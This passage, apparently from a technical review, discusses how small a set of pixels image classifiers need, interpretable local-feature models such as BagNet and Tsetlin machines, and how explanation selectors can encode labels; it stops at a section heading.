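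The sets were larger when the network's label was wrong, by about 2.6% of the image's area after allowing for differences between networks. A smaller check on the Caltech-256 collection gave 3.3%. On CIFAR-10, however, Carter and colleagues found that correctly labelled photographs had consistently larger sets than mislabelled ones. They required the network to reach the same confidence on every set, while ReX accepts any set that restores the label. The photographs, networks and searches also differed, and neither study tested which difference explains the conflicting results. Kelly and colleagues propose using set size to warn of possible errors, but it is unclear from this evidence whether the warning sign should be a large set or a small one.

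### Why do some networks need so little?

Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may indicate overfitting, meaning that a network has learned peculiarities of its training photographs that don't hold in general. Ordinary overfitting lowers accuracy on new photographs. But the networks with the smallest sets were among the most accurate on the validation photographs, while the Inception networks had the largest sets and mostly lower accuracy. This counts against ordinary overfitting, though the networks could still rely on peculiarities that the training and test photographs share, which is the problem that worries Carter and colleagues.

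Small sets may also reflect a tolerance of masking. A photograph with 95% of its pixels set to zero is unlike anything in ordinary training. If a network handles such images poorly, its label will change after little masking, and ReX will report a large set even if the network relied on little of the intact photograph. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that set size seems to indicate how well a network handles masked images. EVA and ConvNeXt-V2 may have an advantage here, because their developers pre-trained both families on images with large parts hidden. This pre-training may explain the small sets, but the comparison didn't include the same network with and without it.

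The input dropout results complicate this explanation, because those networks had also trained on pictures with zeroed pixels, yet their sets grew. The two kinds of training differ a good deal, though, since input dropout removes a fifth of the pixels individually, while masked pre-training hides whole regions. A clean test would train one design in several ways and measure every version with the same search.

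Redundancy could also produce small sets, if a network can recognise an object from any one of several parts, as with the "any" rule in the nine-pixel example. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) show this in photographs with several objects of the same class, such as a basket of strawberries or a row of monitors. Their search tends to keep one or a few of the objects and discard the rest.

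Kelly and colleagues found at least two non-overlapping sets of pixels in a photograph of a seashell. But their comparison used only the best set for each network and photograph, so it can't show whether networks with smaller sets also have more of them.

### How the filler changes the result

SEAMS, a method from Trędowicz and colleagues, gives every pixel a visibility between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the values together over 2,000 steps. The goal is to keep the network's output close to the original, with a penalty for the share of the picture that stays visible. SEAMS fills the hidden areas with a mixture of two altered copies of the same photograph, one heavily blurred and the other distorted.

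When the goal was to preserve the predicted class's probability, the average share of the image left visible ranged from 1.0% to 1.7% across four networks, measured on ten photographs. Two of those networks have only about 28 million weights, so very small visible sets are not limited to very large networks.

Trędowicz and colleagues then tested finished masks with different fillers. With a blurred copy of the photograph in the hidden area, one network gave the original class an average probability of 0.93. With plain grey, the average fell to 0.68. The effect varied widely between photographs:

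| Photograph | Class probability with blurred filler | Class probability with grey filler |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Carousel | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A blurred photograph still contains the rough colours and layout of the scene. For the spaniel and the coucal, the network needed that information as well as the selected pixels, so Trędowicz and colleagues describe their masks as sufficient together with the filler. A figure of 1% with a blurred filler therefore measures something different from a figure of 5% with zeros.

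The filler has an even greater effect when the visible pixels are chosen at random. Carter and colleagues found that Inception v3 correctly labelled 0.75% of photographs from a random 10% of the pixels, with the rest set to zero. Trędowicz and colleagues also kept a random 10%, but filled the gaps by interpolating between the visible pixels, and two other networks gave the correct class average probabilities of 0.44 and 0.52. The networks and measures differ, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Interpolation largely rebuilds the photograph because the visible pixels are scattered evenly across it, while zeros create thousands of false edges around those pixels.

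### How the search, the target and the penalty change it

Two measurements of Inception v3 differ widely even though the architecture is the same. Carter and colleagues needed 9.1% of the image to reach 90% confidence, while Kelly and colleagues needed 23.9% just to restore the label, which is an easier requirement. The two groups used different copies of the network and different photographs, and Carter and colleagues included only photographs that the network had classified with at least 90% confidence. The search method probably matters too. Carter and colleagues' search can pick scattered pixels, while ReX, which Kelly and colleagues used, builds its ranking from regions, which tend to include neighbouring pixels that the network doesn't need.

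Different searches can select different pixels even for the same network, so low overlap between two networks could be an accident of the search. Trędowicz and colleagues checked this by repeating their search with five random starts. Masks for the same network had a correlation of about 0.84, compared with 0.27 between masks for a transformer and a convolutional network, so chance in the search does not explain the difference between networks.

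Pixels chosen for one network can still be useful to the other. With interpolated filler, the top 10% of pixels chosen for the transformer gave an average class probability of 0.59 on the transformer itself and 0.54 on the convolutional network. Random pixels gave 0.44 on the convolutional network, so the advantage was modest. Transfer failed on CIFAR-10, and the difference may come from the filler, the size of the sets or the pictures.

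The size of the set also depends on what it has to preserve. When Trędowicz and colleagues required it to preserve the transformer's overall internal summary of the picture instead of the probability of one class, the visible share rose from 1.7% to 8.6%. A photograph of an ice-cream sundae shows why. The network was almost evenly split between "ice cream" and "chocolate sauce". Preserving the probability of either class took about 1.5% of the picture, on the scoop or the sauce, while preserving the summary took 10.5% and covered both.

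The penalty on visible pixels determines how strongly larger masks are discouraged. Trędowicz and colleagues kept it constant for all networks, so their figures are comparable with one another but not with those from other methods. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) show the effect of changing the penalty in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*. For each photograph, they train a small network to produce a mask that preserves the classifier's label, its class probabilities and its internal values at several layers. The mask must also preserve the label when random noise fills the hidden area. Separate penalties discourage large masks and ragged ones.

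With strong penalties, the mask for a photograph of a dog covered only a small, distinctive area. As the penalties were weakened, the mask grew to include more of the dog and some background, and then the whole animal. *EXP-CAM*, a later paper by the same researchers, reports that without the penalties the mask kept nearly the entire photograph. The classifier's label was the same throughout, so the masks grew because the penalties weakened, not because the classifier needed more pixels.

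Suhail and colleagues report masks covering about 5% of the image for one dog and 2% for one otter, but these are single examples. *EXP-CAM* also sets the penalties separately for each photograph, with a weight on mask size that ranges from 5.3 for a jackfruit to 80 for a window shade. These masks show that a small region can be enough, but they don't measure how much of an image a network needs on average and can't be used to compare networks.

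### One square patch

Another approach avoids the filler by showing a network only one part of the picture. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, trained 16 classifiers on 32 × 32 photographs, each for a different size of square patch, from the full picture down to 2 × 2 pixels. Each classifier cuts a photograph into overlapping patches, enlarges them to a standard size and scores them separately. For each class it keeps the highest score from any patch, and it predicts the class with the highest of these scores.

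As the patches shrank, confidence usually fell abruptly. In 3,492 of 5,000 test photographs, it dropped by more than 0.5 in a single two-pixel reduction in patch width. A study of human vision had found similar sharp drops when it cropped small image fragments slightly, but had not found them in the recognition programs it tested. The size at which the drop occurred varied greatly, even within a class, so there is no single patch size at which photographs become recognisable.

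Fonaryov and Lindenbaum trained a separate classifier for each size, so the weights change along with the size. Some of the sharp drops could come from that change, since separately trained networks can disagree about a difficult photograph. Repeating the training several times for each size would show how much it contributes.

How much of an image a classifier needs also depends on which classes it has to tell apart. With CIFAR-10's original ten classes, small patches were often not enough to separate related ones. A wheel, for example, fits both a car and a truck, and the classifier tended to choose one of the two at the expense of the other. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum therefore switched to a set of less similar classes.

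### Texture or arrangement?

You can't tell from the size of a sufficient set what a network detects in it. Carter and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that convolutional networks rely more on local texture, such as fur, than on an object's overall shape. According to that work, networks trained on ImageNet can classify pictures reduced to their textures, which people can't do. Some of the small masks fit this view. Suhail and colleagues' otter mask covers facial features and fur, and in *EXP-CAM* the confidence was 0.62 for the full photograph and 0.92 for a small piece of jackfruit skin.

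Showing a network a random scatter of pixels tests nearly the opposite case. With one pixel in ten visible, most fine texture is gone, but the rough arrangement of colours remains. Carter and colleagues trained Inception v3 from scratch on such photographs, and it labelled 64.5% of the test photographs correctly, choosing among a thousand classes. A network can therefore learn ImageNet fairly well with little fine texture. We can infer little from this about a network trained on full photographs, which may use texture simply because it is available.

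Trędowicz and colleagues tested networks trained in the ordinary way under two control conditions. When the networks were given a random 10% of the pixels, with the gaps interpolated, the average class probability was 0.52 for the transformer and 0.44 for the convolutional network. When they were given only a central square of the same area, with its texture intact, the averages were 0.14 and 0.17. Both networks did much better with a coarse version of the whole scene than with a detailed view of its middle.

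Trędowicz and colleagues used these conditions to calibrate their measurements, so treating them as a test of texture is an inference. A fixed central square often misses the most distinctive part of an object, and interpolation from every tenth pixel preserves coarser textures. A fairer comparison would remove texture, local shape and arrangement one at a time from the same photographs and measure how much accuracy falls each time.

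## Does building a classifier from local pieces make its decisions explainable?

Building a classifier from local pieces makes its decisions partly explainable. When a classifier adds up scores from small regions, those scores show how much each region contributed to the decision, so there is no need to search for a sufficient set of pixels or choose values to replace the hidden ones. But the score of a single region can be as hard to explain as the output of any other network, and the design discards information about how the parts of an object fit together.

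### How BagNet scores a photograph

Before deep learning, many image classifiers worked like programs that sort documents by counting words. They counted how often certain small visual patterns occurred in a picture and ignored where they occurred. The best of these "bag-of-features" classifiers reached about 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, meaning that the correct class was among the five they scored highest out of a thousand. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, revived the idea with a neural network, BagNet. It classifies a photograph in three steps:

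1. A deep network converts each small square region into 2,048 numbers.
2. A linear classifier turns those numbers into a score for every class.
3. BagNet averages each class's scores over all regions, and softmax converts the averages into probabilities.

The deep network is a modified ResNet-50. Many of the steps that combine neighbouring values in ResNet-50 instead process each position separately in BagNet, which limits the receptive field to a chosen width. Brendel and Bethge tested widths of 9, 17 and 33 pixels. Even the largest region covers only about 2% of each 224 × 224 pixel photograph.

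### What the heatmap shows exactly

The region scores for one class form a heatmap. Suppose that a photograph has three regions that don't overlap, and that BagNet has to choose between "cat" and "dog":

| Region | Cat score | Dog score | Share of final cat score | Share of final dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Fur | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Grass | −3 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| Average or total | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

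Each region's share is its score divided by three, and the shares add up exactly to the final score. "Cat" wins by 1 because the ear adds 2 to its lead, the fur subtracts 1, and the grass adds nothing. These numbers are part of the classifier's actual calculation, whereas an attribution map for an ordinary network only estimates how much each region contributed.

They also let a reader predict what happens if one region changes. If someone covers the fur with a patch that scores 0 for both classes, the final scores become 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", because the other two regions keep their scores. The probability of "cat" rises from 0.73 to 0.88, even though the fur counted in favour of "cat", because it counted more in favour of "dog". A heatmap for one class therefore isn't enough to explain the confidence.

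The breakdown is exact for regions but not for pixels, because real BagNet regions overlap. If regions 33 pixels wide start every 8 pixels, most pixels belong to 16 to 25 of them. The breakdown also doesn't explain how a deep network produces the score for each region. Brendel and Bethge use "interpretability" only for how BagNet combines evidence from the regions.

People can still learn a lot from the highest-scoring regions. For the tench, a fish, these often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers are often photographed holding their catch. Regions with printed text counted towards "book jacket", so BagNet misclassified some images of T-shirts and websites. It labelled a photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the edges of cucumber pieces in the picture looked like green apples. The heatmap shows exactly where this evidence is, but a person has to guess which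 feature of the region produced the score.

### How accurate is it, and do ordinary networks work the same way?

With regions of 17 × 17 pixels, BagNet reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. With 33 × 33 pixels, it reached 87.6%. It processed about 155 photographs per second, compared with 570 for an ordinary ResNet-50.

The size of each region's score mattered surprisingly little. When Brendel and Bethge replaced the scores in BagNet-33's heatmaps with one if they passed a threshold and zero if they didn't, top-5 accuracy fell by only about 3–4% at the best thresholds. BagNet can therefore classify many photographs by counting the regions that score above a threshold for each class.

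They then tested whether ordinary networks behave like BagNets. In one test, they rearranged photographs into textures that roughly preserve local patterns but destroy the overall layout. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, scored 79.4% on the textures and 90.1% on the originals, while people found the textures much harder to recognise. The method for making the textures doesn't work for ResNets and DenseNets, so they couldn't repeat the test on those networks.

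Brendel and Bethge also tested whether distant parts of a photograph affect the class score independently. They covered separate squares one at a time, added up the changes in the score, and compared the total with the change from covering all the squares at once. For BagNet, the two are equal if the squares are far enough apart. For VGG-16, they nearly agreed when the squares were more than 30 pixels apart. They agreed less in deeper and more accurate networks, so those networks combine distant parts in ways that a sum of region scores can't reproduce.

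BagNet's heatmaps also located regions that mattered to other networks. Covering the 100 small squares that BagNet-17 rated highest, about 13% of the photograph, reduced ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class to 0.26. Choosing the squares with the best of four attribution methods applied to ResNet-50 itself reduced it only to 0.38. On VGG-16 the two approaches gave almost the same result, 0.15 and 0.16. But any map that reliably covers the object would do well on this test, so the results show more about where the evidence is than about how a network combines it.

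Brendel and Bethge conclude that many ImageNet networks follow a bag-of-features strategy at least in part. Their evidence is strongest for VGG-16 and weaker for the deeper networks, which more closely resemble later networks. Researchers still disagree about the related claim that such networks rely mainly on texture, and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects it.

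### Why the same readout of an ordinary network is not local

Many ordinary networks end much as BagNet does, by averaging a grid of values over all positions and applying a linear classifier to the result. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) points out that these two steps can be swapped without changing the score. Suppose a grid has two cells with values 4 and 2, and the classifier multiplies by 3. Averaging first gives 3 × 3 = 9. Scoring each cell first gives 12 and 6, which also average 9. Anyone can therefore split the class score of a trained ResNet-50 into 49 cell scores, one for each square of a 7 × 7 grid, without retraining.

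This breakdown is arithmetically as exact as BagNet's. But a BagNet score depends only on the pixels in its own region, while a cell's score in an ordinary network can also depend on pixels far outside its square. The receptive fields of neighbouring cells overlap heavily in a convolutional network, and the cells in a transformer exchange information throughout the calculation. A cell that covers only grass may score highly for "dog" because a dog is elsewhere in the photograph.

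Karjauv tested this on ImageNet photographs in which boxes mark the object. He counted how often at least one cell outside the boxes predicted the correct class, first with the object visible and then with the boxes covered.

| Network | Type | Correct class in background, object visible | Correct class in background, object covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | Convolutional | 55.3% | 24.6% |
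| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin | Transformer | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | Mixed | 90.3% | 37.9% |

Swin and MaxViT changed most, probably because their background cells had been receiving information from the object. The predictions that remained may come from real evidence in the background. For example, with the ball covered, Swin still predicted "basketball" somewhere in the background of 96% of basketball photographs. Karjauv suggests that the court and the players were enough for that prediction.

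ResNet-50's small overall change is the net result of larger increases and decreases. For photographs of the jacamar, a tropical bird, the share with a correct background prediction rose from 33.3% to 71.8% when the bird was covered. Karjauv also examined one photograph of a garden spider. With the spider visible, the cells over its web predicted "spider web", but some switched to "garden spider" when he covered the animal. He then used an image generator to remove the spider, and the cells again predicted "spider web". When he covered the same area of this spiderless picture, some cells again switched to "garden spider", so the covering itself seems to have caused the change.

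This side effect makes it hard to measure how much a network relies on the background. It is still evidence that the readout isn't local, because the cells' predictions changed even though the pixels in their own squares stayed the same. In a BagNet, covering the spider could not change the prediction for any region that doesn't overlap the covered area.

The readout can still help engineers diagnose a classifier's failures. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that standard classifiers tend to misclassify, ResNet-50 was right only 7.2% of the time, but at least one of its cells predicted the correct class in 38.9% of the photographs. Averaging may have obscured that evidence, though with 49 cells, at least one is also more likely to be right by chance.

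The arithmetic holds only if the final classifier is linear. Karjauv trained two versions of ResNet-18, one with a linear final classifier and one with a three-layer final classifier. Their accuracies were similar, at 70.5% and 71.4%, but 52.8% of object cells predicted the correct class in the linear version, compared with 16.3% in the three-layer version. He suggests that the three-layer version may need combinations of features that exist only after averaging.

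### Screening for eye disease

Medical imaging is a good test of BagNet's approach because some diseases first appear as tiny, scattered marks. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, used it to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Their network scores overlapping 33 × 33 pixel regions of a 512 × 512 retinal photograph. An L1 penalty on the region scores during training makes only a few regions stand out. They call this version a sparse BagNet.

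Djoumessi and colleagues trained the sparse BagNet on 34,350 photographs labelled only as healthy or diseased. On 6,956 test photographs, it was 90.6% accurate, compared with 91.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50. They call the two comparable, although the sparse BagNet detected 70.9% of the diseased photographs and ResNet-50 detected 76.5%. The sparse BagNet therefore missed about 100 more cases, but it raised fewer false alarms. On ten datasets from other sources, each network was more accurate on five.

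On photographs in which three eye doctors had marked signs of disease, 94.1% of the sparse BagNet's strongest regions contained at least one marked sign, compared with 65.6% of the regions chosen by an attribution method applied to ResNet-50. These figures measure agreement with the doctors, and regions that disagree with them could still accurately show what ResNet-50 used. The researchers did not measure how much of the marked disease the regions missed.

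Djoumessi and colleagues also asked six eye doctors, three of them co-authors, to look for the disease with different kinds of help. Each task used 60 photographs, 20 each of healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease. The researchers chose the photographs so that the network misclassified a quarter of each group.

| Help given | Accuracy, all photographs | Accuracy, mild disease | Average time per photograph |
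|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 48.3% | 15.2 seconds |
| Network's prediction and confidence | 75.8% | 61.7% | 15.9 seconds |
| Prediction, confidence and up to 12 highlighted regions | 78.6% | 73.3% | 11.7 seconds |

Most of the overall gain in accuracy came from the prediction. The highlighted regions added 2.8 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Even for mild disease, where the regions seemed to help more, the difference between the two kinds of help was not statistically significant. The gain in speed is better established. The doctors were about a quarter faster with highlighted regions than with either of the other arrangements.

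The doctors in the study never saw highlighted regions from an ordinary network, so we don't know whether BagNet's exact scores helped them more than an attribution map would have. When BagNet was wrong, its help had no detectable effect on the doctors' accuracy, but this comparison used only 15 photographs per task.

*This actually looks like that* (2024), another follow-up, tries to explain the region scores themselves. It compares 33-pixel regions with ten learned prototypes, so a user can see which typical pattern a region resembles. On retinal scans with fatty deposits, the model was about as accurate as a BagNet and a ResNet-50.

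### Readable rules for small patches

A convolutional Tsetlin machine replaces the network inside each region with logical rules. In *The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*, Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues (2019) convert each picture to pixels that are either on or off. Each rule lists which pixels in a small patch must be on and which must be off, and can also restrict where in the picture the patch may be. A rule applies if at least one patch meets all its conditions. Each rule that applies adds a learned weight to a class's score or subtracts one from it, and the machine picks the class with the highest score.

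A simple test shows what such a rule looks like. The pictures have 4 × 4 pixels, all random except for a 2 × 2 patch in the top right corner. A diagonal line there means class 1, and a horizontal or vertical line means class 0. A rule for class 1 can require a patch in that corner whose top left and bottom right pixels are on and whose other two are off. Even with 40% of the training labels deliberately reversed, the machine reached 99.99% accuracy, compared with 91.05% for a simple convolutional network.

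It also did well on small greyscale images. With 10 × 10 patches, its average accuracy was 99.33% on MNIST's digits and 91.18% on Fashion-MNIST's clothing, between that of a simple convolutional network (99.06% and 90.7%) and a more advanced one (99.56% and 92.0%). Some of its rules for a zero describe the digit's upper left, upper right, lower left and lower right curves, which a person can recognise.

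But these results used 8,000 rules per class, or 80,000 in total. Although each rule is clear, nobody can read that many to understand a classifier. With 250 rules per class, accuracy on clothing images fell to 88.25%.

Larger colour pictures make this problem harder. In *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*, Shende, Granmo and colleagues (2025) trained a machine with 25,000 rules to recognise seven attributes of celebrity faces, such as smiling. It was 86.5% accurate, compared with 88.8% for ResNet-50. They chose a balanced set of attributes because the machine is very sensitive to differences in how common the classes are.

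Shende and colleagues acknowledge that one can't explain a prediction from individual rules without considering how the rules interact. They therefore draw each applicable rule's conditions everywhere it matches, weight the drawings and add them up, which produces another picture to interpret. This picture contains more information than a heatmap, since it shows which pixel values the rules require as well as where they apply, but the researchers did not test whether it helps people understand the decision.

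### What local pieces cannot express

A BagNet adds up evidence from pieces of an image regardless of whether the pieces belong together. In Brendel and Bethge's example, a picture of five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a real bicycle, because the frame and saddle don't affect how much evidence each wheel adds.

A BagNet cannot make some distinctions, however well its network scores each region. Suppose every picture shows two shapes on the same plain background, too far apart to fit in one region, and the classifier must decide whether their colours match. Let each red shape add *r* to the score for "match", each blue shape add *b*, and the background add *k*, with a positive total meaning "match". Two red shapes give 2*r* + *k* and two blue shapes give 2*b* + *k*, and both totals must be positive for the classifier to answer correctly.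 A red and a blue shape give *r* + *b* + *k*, which is the average of those two totals. This total is therefore also positive, so the classifier wrongly answers "match".

A Tsetlin machine can solve this problem because each rule votes only once, no matter how many patches satisfy it. One rule for red and one for blue would give two votes when the colours differ and one when they match. Its rules can also specify a position, which preserves some information about arrangement. But a rule tied to one part of the picture may fail if the object moves, as a fixed-position classifier does. A rule that applies anywhere can't require one part to be above another unless both fit in the same patch.

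It is hard to tell how much accuracy a classifier loses on ImageNet by being built from local pieces. BagNet-33's top-5 accuracy is 87.6%, well below the 95.1% of the ResNet-50 that Karjauv tested, but that network probably benefited from better training. Its top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which its highest-scoring class is correct, was 80.3%, compared with 76.1% for the ResNet50 that Carter and colleagues used. The gap also combines two losses, since a small region can't contain a large shape and averaging discards the arrangement of the regions. BagNet's accuracy improves as its regions grow from 17 to 33 pixels, which suggests that at least the first loss matters.

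Larger regions help more with some diseases than with others. In *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens (2025) trained a BagNet and a ResNet-50 in the same way to grade two eye diseases. For diabetic retinopathy, BagNet's accuracy was 85.9% and ResNet-50's was 85.7%. For age-related macular degeneration, which can cause larger areas of damage, BagNet scored 74.5% and ResNet-50 78.2%. ResNet-50's receptive field is 427 pixels wide, compared with 33 for BagNet, so it can cover a large damaged area at once.

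Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens then added a layer that lets BagNet's regions exchange information before the final scoring. Accuracy on macular degeneration rose to 76.8%, or 77.3% with a penalty that favours sparse heatmaps. The heatmap's values still average exactly to the class score, but each value can now depend on pixels outside its own region, as in Karjauv's readout. Even so, on diabetic retinopathy, the regions highlighted by the sparse version contained damage marked by doctors more often than those highlighted by the plain BagNet.

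## Is a small set of pixels a good explanation?

A small set of pixels can be a good explanation, but its size is weak evidence that it is one. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, note that researchers typically assume a smaller sufficient set gives a better interpretation. A good explanation also has to be true of the classifier, include whatever the decision depended on, survive unimportant changes and be useful to a person. Small sets usually meet the first requirement in a narrow sense, because the network returns the label when given only those pixels and the filler, but they do worse on the other three.

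### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* defines sufficient, necessary and complete pixel sets. A set is necessary if replacing it with the filler changes the label while the rest of the photograph stays intact. A set is complete if it is both sufficient and necessary. Each definition also requires that no smaller part of the set meets the same condition. A necessary set is therefore a breaking set for one alteration, replacement with the filler.

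In the nine-pixel image, completeness separates rules that have equally small sufficient sets. When all nine pixels are on and the filler is "off", one pixel is sufficient for both the centre rule and the "any" rule. The complete set for the centre rule is also one pixel, but for the "any" rule it is all nine, because the answer stays "yes" until the last pixel is turned off. For the majority rule, any five pixels form a complete set.

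None of these definitions accounts for the network's confidence. The paper therefore adds a "1-complete" set, which is complete and also reproduces the confidence for the whole photograph. In one example, a ResNet50 labelled a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of pixels was enough for the same label, but at a confidence of only 0.04. A complete set raised the confidence to about 0.76, and masking that set changed the label to "toilet seat". The 1-complete set needed many more pixels to bring the confidence back down to 0.6, and covered 82% of the image. Because these extra pixels lowered the confidence, they counted against the decision, and an explanation that shows only the smallest sufficient set omits them.

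The paper compares ResNet50, MobileNet (a small convolutional network) and a Swin transformer on three collections of photographs. Sufficient sets found with ReX averaged about 4% of the image, and 1-complete sets about 53%. On ImageNet, ResNet50 generally had the smallest sufficient and complete sets. Swin's sufficient sets were also small, but its complete sets were slightly larger than MobileNet's.

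The 53% figure probably overstates how much of the image is needed to match the original confidence. The algorithm adds pixels in a fixed order until the confidence matches to four decimal places, so it can miss smaller sets that also match. Still, the 1-complete sets depended less than the sufficient sets on the method used to rank the pixels. With rankings from two other explanation methods, LIME and Grad-CAM, the 1-complete sets averaged 54% and 59% of the image. Sufficient sets averaged 14% with LIME, and with Grad-CAM they ranged from about 5% on ResNet50 to about 60% on Swin. Unlike two 4% sets, which may not overlap at all, two sets that each cover 53% of an image must share at least 6% of it.

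### Small additions and rival explanations

In image classifiers, a set of pixels that is sufficient for a label does not always stay sufficient when more of the photograph becomes visible. In the paper's ladybug photograph, a small set of pixels was enough for the label "ladybug", but restoring a few more (the paper gives the number as 10 in one place and 20 in another) changed the label to "newt". Restoring the whole photograph changed it back to "ladybug". The small set therefore shows how the network responds to one heavily masked picture, but little about how it responds to the many pictures between that one and the original.

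A stricter definition requires the label to stay the same no matter which hidden pixels are restored. But 20 hidden pixels allow more than a million combinations, and a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels. The paper proves that finding exact pixel sets that meet this definition is intractable, so its software approximates them.

An image can also have several small sets of pixels that are each enough for a classifier to identify it. In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) divide a photograph into irregular patches of similar pixels and, as Jiang and colleagues did with squares, look for minimal groups that are enough when the rest is blurred. They use beam search, which develops several promising groups in parallel rather than just one. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, they show three different groups that are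 each enough for a ResNet50 to classify the image.

Someone who saw only one of these groups might conclude that the bird would become unrecognisable if a branch covered those pixels. That could be wrong, because another group might still be visible. A single group can therefore be accurate but misleading as an explanation, and Jiang and colleagues' counts suggest that this is common.

Earlier researchers proposed showing all the minimal groups in a graph, but Rathore and Tadepalli say these graphs take people longer to understand. They instead name the parts in each group, such as "head, wing and beak", and look for a short list of combinations that covers most photographs of a class. They get the names by matching each photograph to a similar one that people have labelled. This method assigned the right part to about 84% of patches across 158 classes. The list is easier to read than hundreds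 of masks, but it can't replace the classifier, because the same combination may fit several classes, as "head, wing and beak" fits most birds.

### When the choice of pixels gives away the label

Searching for a sufficient set is slow, so some methods train a network to select the pixels in one step. A second network, the predictor, then classifies the picture from the selected pixels alone. Engineers often train the two together, rewarding accurate labels and small selections. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that this joint training can produce small selections that lead to accurate labels but are worthless as explanations.

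The selector receives the whole picture, so it can work out the label itself and encode it in the position of the pixels it keeps, as in the earlier example of top rows for cats and bottom rows for dogs. One pixel is enough if the selector keeps the top left one for every cat and the top right one for every dog. A person who sees the selected pixel would think that a bit of wall in the corner of the picture identified the cat, when the selector used the whole animal.

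This is the encoding problem, and it occurs in practice. L2X, a method of this type, identified MNIST digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single selected pixel, compared with 97.8% for a network using the whole image. The selected pixel's position can encode the digit, since there are 784 possible positions and only ten digits. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the image determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as classes, joint training with a penalty on the number of selected pixels favours selecting at most one. Selecting no pixels can also encode one class.

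To expose such codes, they train a separate evaluator on pictures in which they have hidden each pixel with probability one half. Because the hidden positions are random, the evaluator can learn only from the values of the visible pixels. Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor the same way, then trains the selector to find small sets of pixels from which that predictor can classify the picture.

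| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the separate evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy falls almost to the 10% expected from guessing. INVASE is another published method. BASE-X is a version of REAL-X with joint training, so the gap between the last two rows comes largely from how the predictor is trained. The comparison is slightly uneven because the methods selected different numbers of pixels, and larger selections are easier to classify. The evaluator was also trained on images with about half their pixels visible, which prepared it poorly for a single pixel. But no evaluator could reliably identify which of ten digits an image shows from the value of one pixel.

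With joint training, an explanation can also omit an input that determines which other inputs matter. In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, a blood test for heart injury may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting a patient's risk. A selector can use the blood test to choose between the two and then show only the chosen image, so the explanation omits the test. In three artificial datasets with a deciding input of this kind, REAL-X always selected it, while the jointly trained methods did so in 24% to 62% of cases.

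### Can a selector be prevented from encoding?

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, argue that earlier remedies reduce encoding without removing its cause. They illustrate the problem with two numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, whose sum is the label:

| First number | Second number | Sum | What the selector shows |
|---|---|---|---|
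| 1 | 1 | 2 | First number is 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Second number is 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Second number is 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

If we know only that the first number is 1, the sum is equally likely to be 1 or 2. But this selector shows the first number only when the sum is 2, so anyone who knows how the selector works and sees the first number can be certain that the sum is 2. Oosterhuis and colleagues call this label leakage, which occurs when the label's probability changes once we know that the selector chose what to show. They also define feature leakage, in which the choice reveals the values of hidden inputs. Here it reveals that the second number is 1.

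They prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values that selection reveals. A selector that uses the whole image to choose will usually violate this condition, even if its predictor was trained on random masks.

Their own method, SUWR, starts with everything hidden and reveals the input in steps. At each step it uses only the values already visible to choose what to reveal next or whether to stop, and revealed values stay visible. This rules out leakage, but it also means that the first choice can't depend on the picture. SUWR therefore starts out like a fixed-position classifier and adapts as it reveals more. If the object could be anywhere, SUWR may have to reveal a lot of background before finding it, and those pixels belong in the explanation because they guided the search.

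Researchers still disagree about how to test for encoding. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) point out that no general account existed of where the extra predictive power comes from, and propose a definition of encoding based on conditional dependence. The separate evaluator can also miss deliberate codes. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tested it on words selected from film reviews to encode the prediction. With only ten words or word fragments, the evaluator's accuracy was 83.7%, high enough for the selections to pass the test.

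Encoding is less of a danger when the network being explained was never trained on selected pixels, because it had no chance to learn a code. The search can still tailor the pixels to that network, as the poor transfer of Carter and colleagues' pixel sets to other networks suggests.

### Training a network to give short reasons

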